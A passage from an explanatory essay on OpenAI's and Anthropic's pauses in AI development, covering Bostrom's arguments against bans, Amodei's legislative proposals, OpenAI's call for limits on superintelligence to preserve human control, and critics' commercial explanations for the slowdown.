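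A lasting refusal would require governments, and Bostrom lists many ways their efforts could go wrong. Research might move to less cooperative countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms might improve during a ban, so that AI advanced explosively once the ban ended. A ban strict enough to prevent this could require oppressive surveillance, or become permanent even after the danger had passed. Amodei nevertheless wants Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models, and to forbid developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train new ones.

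Companies may not be able to coordinate without such a law. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that courts might treat a joint slowdown by competitors as a cartel, and that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal.

Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay calling for limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They warned that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. Under their proposal, developers could raise the limit in steps as they proved their safeguards worked. OpenAI said it would rather give up superintelligence altogether than build one at the expense of human control. This goes further than any of the pauses, but OpenAI's reason is still that superintelligence could be dangerous.

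The companies may have other motives. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors, and the journalist Reed Albergotti thinks a slowdown suits the laboratories because each new model costs so much more than the last. If he is right, the next model may not earn enough to justify its cost, which gives them a commercial reason to slow down, much as satisfied demand would. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells them chips, sees no need to slow down.

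OpenAI and Anthropic paused because they considered their models or their security inadequate, and they planned to continue once they had improved them. OpenAI restarted within two weeks, and Anthropic named a month for resuming. Neither has said publicly that it paused because nobody needed the next model. South Africa's government, by contrast, had no date for rebuilding its bombs because it had decided it no longer needed them.
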